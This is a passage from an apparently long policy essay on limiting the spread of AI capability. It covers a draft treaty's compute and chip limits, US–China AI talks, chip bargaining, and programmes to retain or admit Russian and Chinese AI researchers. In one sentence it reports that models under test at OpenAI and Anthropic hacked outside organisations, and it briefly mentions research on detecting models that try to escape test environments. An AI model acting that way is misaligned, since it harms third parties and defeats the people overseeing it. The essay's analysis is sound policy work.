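The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, goes much further than assistance. It aims to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt. Because the two countries don't trust each other, most of the checks would be on hardware.

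The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is estimated to have used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and the coalition would develop on-chip tamper-resistant mechanisms to reduce the need for visits.

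The limit is 16 H100s rather than 1,000 because of how long each number would take to reach the banned level. If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and averages half that rate, 16 would need four years and 1,000 would need 23 days. Sixteen would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks.

The inventory would therefore have to be very accurate. If a country had a million such chips and its records were accurate to 1 per cent, 10,000 could be missing, enough to complete a banned run in a little over two days. Measurement errors at uranium plants posed a similar problem. Chips that never appeared in the records are more like Syria's undeclared munitions. The draft provides for searching for them through supply records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

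Hardware limits also weaken as methods improve. If developers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the calculations, 16 hidden chips could do in five months what now takes four years. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which is much harder to check than a building. The 16-chip limit is aimed at training and would not stop someone from running a stolen model, since seven chips are enough to run the rounded version in the earlier example.

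Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, that inspections could expose sensitive information, and that the plan lacks political support. They believe it would work technically if governments adopted it now. They also suggest that other countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining, which is the part of the plan closest to threat reduction assistance.

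A smaller project would be to develop the inspection tools jointly, without agreeing on any limits. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests while they were still enemies. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, the host could inspect the visiting aircraft and its sensors, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. A device that monitors chips would need similar safeguards, because the host would suspect that it was sending out model weights and the visitor would suspect that the host had tampered with it. Each side would have more reason to trust a device that its own engineers had helped design and could take apart.

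### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks achieved little. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

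The US and Chinese governments agreed to new talks on AI after the Beijing summit of May 2026. They held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another session by November. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

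American commentators disagree about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, want technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of problems: cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would describe how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, without making its own precautions depend on the other's. They cite the 2024 nuclear statement as a model, since each government already had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge. They would leave export controls, China's open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

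The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in September, is more ambitious. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models they were testing had hacked outside organisations. It proposes five results:

1. an emergency channel for AI safety;
2. an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development;
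3. a working group on how to slow it;
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment (making models do what people intend) and on controlling them;
5. a statement by the two presidents about the danger of losing control of AI.

The September summit clearly produced the first. It also set a date for more talks, but on "risks and benefits", which is much vaguer than a group on slowing development.

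The fourth proposal would come closest to giving a rival safety technology without getting anything in return. The Center argues that alignment research provides no lasting competitive advantage, and that the United States might benefit from publishing it even if China did not reciprocate, because a safer Chinese model is safer for everyone. This is the old argument that helping a rival also helps oneself. But training on human feedback made models more useful as well as better behaved, so some alignment research has commercial value. The argument is stronger for methods that detect a model's attempts to escape its test environment than for methods that make it a better assistant.

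Beijing also has conditions. The Center cites a post from China's state broadcaster that it says many people read as a signal before the September session. In it, the broadcaster asked Washington to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and to show that any rules also applied to American companies. The second demand resembles the Russian officials' request to see American sites in return for access to theirs. The Center considers the Chinese demand mostly met, which seems generous because one of its examples is an Illinois law under which independent audits don't start until 2028.

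A Chinese commentary after the summit, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed practical work for the November talks: common risk grades, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. It also proposed consequences for a side that failed to report. This is more demanding than the exchange MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind, though both start from the need for shared definitions.

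Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

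United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the session due by November for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described it as planned for that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

### Offering chips in return for safety

The United States has chips that China wants and cannot yet make equally well. China complains that American export controls on chips and chip-making equipment are an attempt to hold back its development. The United States might therefore be able to offer China better chips in exchange for concessions such as limits on releasing dangerous models.

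MacCarthy and Schonander oppose this bargain. They think the talks should build trust through shared technical work before anyone tries to negotiate limits, and that export controls belong in a separate forum. They also quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, as saying that tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that a grand bargain on AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

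Another objection is that chips are fungible, and easier to put to another use than a rail car for transporting warheads was. Suppose the United States supplies 10,000 chips for safety testing, and China would otherwise have used 5,000 of its own for that purpose. China can then move those 5,000 to training new models, even if inspectors confirm that every American chip is running tests. If the inspectors leave, it can move the American chips too.

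Chips may also be a weaker incentive than they appear. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said in November that orders had been few because China was trying to develop its own chips. He has an interest in presenting American policy as generous and Chinese chips as "many years behind". But if he is right about the orders, China would probably want better chips than the H200 before accepting limits on its models, and Washington is least willing to sell those.

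The Commerce Department announced its restrictions on overseas data centres three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, though The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing friction over chips. So the two governments can at least talk about safety while they disagree over hardware. Letting the other side's inspectors into a data centre would require much more trust. China might well suspect that the United States, which is trying to limit China's computing power, would use the inspections to find out how much it has.

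## Retaining and redirecting AI researchers

Weapons scientists in the 1990s worked mainly for their own state, and the ISTC could make a difference because many of them earned about $100 a month. Leading AI researchers mostly work for companies that pay them well, and many of the foreign employers who want them are American. An American-funded science centre that paid a researcher to stay in Moscow or Beijing might therefore be outbidding an American company rather than an Iranian weapons programme.

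The idea makes more sense in the narrower case where a state's AI sector has run out of money or become unsafe to work in, and those likely to hire its researchers include governments or armed groups that the donor fears.

### Who would qualify

The ISTC could ask whether someone had worked on weapons, although auditors found that nobody checked the answers properly. In AI, that question would miss most of the people who matter. In March 2022, experts told Fortune (2022) that most of Russia's top AI engineers worked in business or academia and were generally reluctant to do military work. A civilian career is weak evidence of what someone could do for a weapons programme, because an engineer who has taught a model to find tumours in medical scans could teach one to find tanks in drone footage.

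American immigration rules for Soviet scientists show how hard it would be to define which AI researchers a program should cover. The Department of Homeland Security's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005) required expertise "clearly applicable" to designing, developing or producing weapons of mass destruction. A warhead designer plainly meets that test, but it would cover nearly every machine-learning engineer if read loosely and almost none if read strictly.

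A centre could instead count publications, as the Soros foundation did when it needed to pay people quickly. This would be easy in Russia, where a few institutes produce much of the published research. Skoltech (2026), a technical university in Moscow, says it accounted for about 20 per cent of Russia's contribution to the leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. But a rule based on papers would favour academics over company engineers who know how to keep a large training run going but have never published on it.

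It would probably be better to select people by what they had done before a fixed date, such as leading the training of a large model or adapting AI for a weapon. The date would remove the incentive to train new people for the grants. The centre could also test applicants, for example by watching them diagnose a failed training run, whereas donors in the 1990s could hardly ask a physicist to prove he could design a bomb. The test would show whether applicants had rare skills, but not whether they were likely to sell those skills.

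When the war ends, engineers who build military drones in Russia and Ukraine may be closer to the position Soviet weapons scientists were in. They do military work mainly for their governments, and peace could cut the orders suddenly. Their knowledge would also be fresh, unlike that of an Iraqi chemist who had last made nerve agent twelve years earlier. In Ukraine, a donor could work through the science centre in Kyiv, which already supports displaced scientists. In Russia, it would need the consent of a government that has spent years expelling such programmes and may prefer to keep its engineers building drones. Nobody can yet know how many engineers will want to leave, so a donor would do well to ask them before designing the grants.

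### The cost of paying 1,000 people

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that American companies were offering "sport star salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". This is a remark rather than a survey finding, and such salaries can go only to a small elite. Still, a single $100 million package would equal nearly an eighth of all the money the ISTC granted in its first 17 years, when it supported about 76,000 scientists.

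The foreign offers of the 1990s were also far above Russian pay. The reported Iranian offer of $5,000 a month was 50 times a typical salary. But a donor could quadruple a Russian physicist's income for $3,600 a year, while doing the same for an engineer who earns $40,000 would cost $120,000 a year.

Suppose a hypothetical centre supports 1,000 people. The figures below are invented, apart from the chip price. Each person would stay for half of what a foreign employer offers, and the centre pays exactly enough to bring their income to that level.

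| Group | People | Yearly pay at home | Foreign offer | Grant per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 900 | $40,000 | $150,000 | $35,000 | $31.5 million |
| Senior researchers | 90 | $100,000 | $1 million | $400,000 | $36 million |
| Research leaders | 10 | $300,000 | $20 million | $9.7 million | $97 million |

The grants come to $164.5 million a year. Administration and checks, at 10 per cent of the grants, add $16.5 million. If the centre also provided four H100 chips per person, it would need 4,000 chips. At the $31,250 a chip implied by Scher and colleagues, these would cost $125 million, or about $31 million a year if they last four years. Running them constantly at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, would add about $5 million a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The total would be roughly $217 million a year, more than four times what the ISTC granted in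 an average year. This excludes taxes, buildings and any rise in pay.

Ten people account for 59 per cent of the grant money. Excluding them would reduce the programme's cost to about $110 million a year, but it would lose the researchers a foreign programme would most want. If one in ten of the other 990 would have left without a grant, and the grants kept all of those people, the smaller programme would spend about $1.1 million a year for each person it kept from leaving.

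The result depends heavily on how much people want to stay. If they would accept a third of the foreign offer instead of half, the grants would fall from $164.5 million to about $94 million. But foreign companies could raise their offers, and employers at home might cut salaries once they knew that the centre would make up the difference. A legislature would also be unlikely to approve $9.7 million a year for one foreign researcher, even if the grant were good value. Such a centre could afford ordinary engineers in a collapsing economy, but it would probably have to leave top researchers to companies or immigration officials.

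### Computing time as a grant

Many researchers need chips as well as money, and a grant of computing time could be worth more to them than it costs the donor. Computing capacity is scarce in Russia, for example. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* puts Russia's data-centre capacity at 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. It reports that two Ukrainian drone attacks in October knocked out 11 per cent of Russia's capacity, and that repairs will take up to six months. The head of AI development at Yandex, a large Russian internet company, complained that the capacity "simply isn't there".

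The donor could keep the chips in its own country and give researchers accounts on them. Its staff could then record how long each person used the chips and close an account in minutes. The donor would have much stronger access rights than the United States had in Russia, where US officials needed permission to visit a rail car their government had paid for. The threat of losing an account would also somewhat influence a researcher who had no other source of chips, but not one whose employer owned a data centre.

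But researchers could use the computing time to build the capability that worries the donor. If an H100 averages 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, one person's four chips would take about 58 days to pass 10²² calculations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. If the researchers could pool all 4,000 chips, they would reach the proposed ban level of 10²⁴ in less than six days. The centre would therefore have to limit the size of each job and stop users from combining their accounts.

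A stricter centre could let researchers run and study existing models but not train large new ones. Monitoring under the draft treaty would also start by distinguishing these two activities. Even then, the centre's staff could tell from the records how long the chips ran, but not whether a vision model was meant for farming or for artillery. To find out, they would have to inspect code and data, which a company might refuse to share. Researchers would also keep what they learned on the donor's machines after their accounts closed.

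### What the researchers would work on

In the 1990s, Russian institutes could develop a civilian product, such as a gas-leak detector, and find no buyers. Many companies would pay for AI researchers' civilian work, but that work often advances the same capabilities that military users want. A centre for AI researchers would therefore have to choose its projects more carefully than the ISTC did.

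Moving AI researchers into safety research, which seems the natural choice, could still create risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a safety advance can make a system more suitable for deployment, and that some projects may be risky enough to be unwise even for one country working alone. For example, a drone-control model that is too unreliable to use could enter service once researchers make it reliable. Some safety research raises less of this concern. A method for showing that a data centre is not training a forbidden model adds little to what any model can do, which is one reason the paper favours work on verification. But verification needs people who understand chips and security, so many researchers who train models would have to learn a new field.

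A researcher paid to find and repair weaknesses in hospital software also practises breaking into it. Work on weather forecasts or new materials is less obviously dangerous, and might suit people who would rather do science than guard against AI.

A foreign-funded laboratory in a rival state can produce good research and keep talented people there. Microsoft opened one in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 its staff introduced deep residual networks, a way of building much deeper neural networks that advanced AI worldwide, and the laboratory's first head later founded a Chinese AI company. Microsoft was there to do business and wanted these results, but a government that had funded the same laboratory to slow the spread of AI skills would have to count them as a failure.

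The case for redirecting researchers would be much stronger if governments first eliminated some of their current jobs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban certain research on algorithms. Researchers in that field would have dangerous skills and no lawful way to use them, much like weapons designers whose laboratories had lost their orders. Grants for civilian work could ease the transition and perhaps reduce opposition to the treaty.

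### Letting them in instead

In October 1992, the U.S. Congress both offered Soviet scientists "alternatives to emigration" and made it easier for them to emigrate to the United States. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* allowed scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields to seek permanent residence without a job offer or an advanced degree. The original limit was 750 scientists, not counting their families.

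About 300 of the visa programme's 750 places were still unused when it expired in 1996. The Department of Homeland Security later explained that applicants had struggled to obtain proof of their expertise and officials had struggled to judge it. Congress revived the programme in September 2002 for four years and raised the limit to 950. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau would now vouch for applicants, because it had dealt with them and their institutes for years. Applicants were to write to the official who coordinated the science centres, so the visa programme could use knowledge gained through the retention programme. But the new rule was published only in April 2005, 17 months before the programme's authority ended.

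Far fewer people received visas than the 12,500 whom the ISTC had paid by March 1996, but the visas cost very little. The department estimated that filling the 500 remaining places would cost $95,000 in filing fees, most of which the applicants would pay. Immigrants also support themselves once they have jobs, while retention grants have to continue for as long as the danger does.

The price difference would be even larger for AI researchers, because the donor would not have to match a $20 million salary if a company in its own country was willing to pay it. But admitting researchers moves their capability to the donor instead of leaving it unused, so other states may reasonably see it as competition. It also does nothing to help the country they leave.

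The White House's *FY 2022 Emergency Supplemental Assistance to Ukraine* (2022) proposed letting Russians with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering fields, including artificial intelligence, apply for US visas without an employer's sponsorship. Officials would aim to decide within 90 days, and the authority would last four years. The stated purpose was to "undercut Russia's innovative potential". The proposal would not have needed Russia's consent and, unlike threat reduction, was meant to weaken Russia.

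Congress dropped the idea from its aid package for Ukraine, as Roll Call's *Congress excludes protections for Afghan evacuees in Ukraine bill* (2022) reported. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Green Card Provisions Dropped Ukraine Bill* had objected that Russians would get residence ahead of workers who had waited years for it, and that the White House had not explained how the visas would harm Russian innovation. The first objection is fair, but the second is less convincing because a country that loses its engineers will presumably invent less.

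Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, introduced a similar bill in May 2025 for up to 3,000 Russian scientists a year. T-invariant's *Brains Won't Drain Themselves* reports that no committee has considered the bill, and describes obstacles that it would leave in place. Security checks for a two-week visit can take a year or more, so a Russian physicist can hardly attend an interview or meet American colleagues. In January 2026 the United States suspended immigrant visas indefinitely, which closed the remaining route. One scientist who had been refused a visa wanted Congress to pass the bill quickly or drop it, because a long debate might lead Russia to detain people before they could leave.

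### Where Russian specialists have gone

Many Russians left without an American programme to help them. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) tracked 15,543 active software developers who had listed a Russian location on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2021. By November 2022, 11.1 per cent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers in ten other countries in the region. The Russian figure had been 7.4 per cent in June 2022, before Russia's partial mobilisation.

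A further 13.2 per cent of the Russians had removed their location or given an unusable one, compared with 2.4 per cent elsewhere. Adding both groups gives 24.3 per cent, which may be the basis for the headline of Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) that one in four might have left. This figure is better read as an upper estimate, because people who stayed in Russia also had reasons to hide their location. The developers who left had been more active and more central among their collaborators than those who stayed. So Russia lost more talent than the head count suggests, though Wachs studied software developers in general, not AI researchers.

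The destinations were mostly unthreatening. Wachs estimates that arrivals increased the number of local developers by 42 per cent in Armenia, 60 per cent in Cyprus and 94 per cent in Georgia. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) reports that academic researchers' moves to Israel rose by 175 per cent after the war began, while moves to the United States, Britain and France each fell by more than 20 per cent. The war drove people to leave, but visa rules and ease of travel seem to have influenced where they went.

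IT specialists who left Russia did not always stop working for it. The country's digital minister said that 100,000 of them, a tenth of the total, had left, and that 80 per cent of those still worked for the Russian market from abroad. He had reason to understate the loss. But even if the true share was half what he said, giving an engineer a visa to move abroad may not change whom he works for, and neither may paying him to stay in Moscow.

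Most of the Russian emigrants do not seem to be going back. The Moscow Times' *Around 650k Russian Wartime Emigres Remain Abroad* (2026) counts about 650,000 people from all occupations still abroad, and calls this an undercount. A survey described in The Bell's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* found that no more than 8 per cent had returned since summer 2023. Goble's *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years* (2025) cites a Moscow university study that reached the opposite conclusion to the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who has claimed that scholars are returning in large numbers. Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over* cites an estimate that 18 per cent of Ukraine's scientists have left the country.

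Russian AI research has shrunk but not disappeared. Yandex's research team still had five papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference (Yandex Research, *Papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025*). Researchers who remain in Russia may find it harder to get work. Russian vacancies in science and engineering fell by 34.5 per cent in 2025, and those at IT companies by 44 per cent, according to Gazeta.Ru (2026). Beginners were affected most. If that continues, a modest grant could help a young engineer in Novosibirsk much as $500 helped a scientist there in 1993, though a Western government might not want to pay Russian engineers while Russia was still at war.

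### Researchers whom Beijing keeps at home

China is using travel restrictions to retain AI experts, a method that requires no grants. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that some AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Officials select them based on their importance to the country as well as their rank. Earlier rules covered people such as nuclear scientists and executives of state companies.

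China has since expanded these controls. On 15 September 2026 it announced exit bans for people it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad (InternetUA, 2026). It is unclear how many people these rules cover, and China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the earlier rules.

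In the model of a scientist's choice, an exit ban raises the chance that someone will stop him, and a travel ban on his family makes leaving more painful. Both can outweigh a very large foreign salary. But the restrictions apply only once officials recognize that a person is important, so an ambitious engineer has a reason to leave early in his career. The restrictions may also make Chinese companies less attractive to Chinese researchers who are already abroad.

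A foreign donor has little to add here. Grants to keep these researchers in China would pay for something the police already enforce, and would help Chinese companies pay their wages. A donor that wanted more contact with the researchers, for instance to work together on verification, would do better to issue them visas promptly and ask Beijing for travel permits.

### When AI does more of the research

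Paying to retain researchers is worthwhile only while they are scarce and necessary. Figures from the AI developer Anthropic suggest that this is changing. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted that May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of code Claude writes also does not measure its share of the research.

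OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days, while people still set the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

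Independent evidence also suggests that people remain necessary. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from unpublished conference research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and newer models may do better, but the results fit the developers' own accounts, in which AI systems carry out the work and people decide what is worth doing and whether the answer is right.

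Partial automation could make a few researchers more important and most of them less important. If a hostile programme needs 50 researchers and AI then takes over 80 per cent of each person's work at negligible cost, ten people can do what 50 did. An average engineer becomes easier to replace, so paying 900 of them to stay achieves less. But the programme has to recruit only ten good people, and keeping two of them away removes a fifth of its human capacity. A donor would have reason to move money from the first row of the table towards the second and third, where each person costs far more.

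If AI could do the remaining 20 per cent as well, retaining researchers would do almost nothing to stop a buyer with enough chips and a capable model, and a donor would do better to guard the chips and models. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The ISTC opened 16 months after its parties signed the agreement. With a similar delay, a centre that governments agreed to at the end of 2026 might start paying people in 2028, the earliest of those dates. Its grants should therefore be short, and its rules should let it stop when the skills it pays for are no longer scarce.
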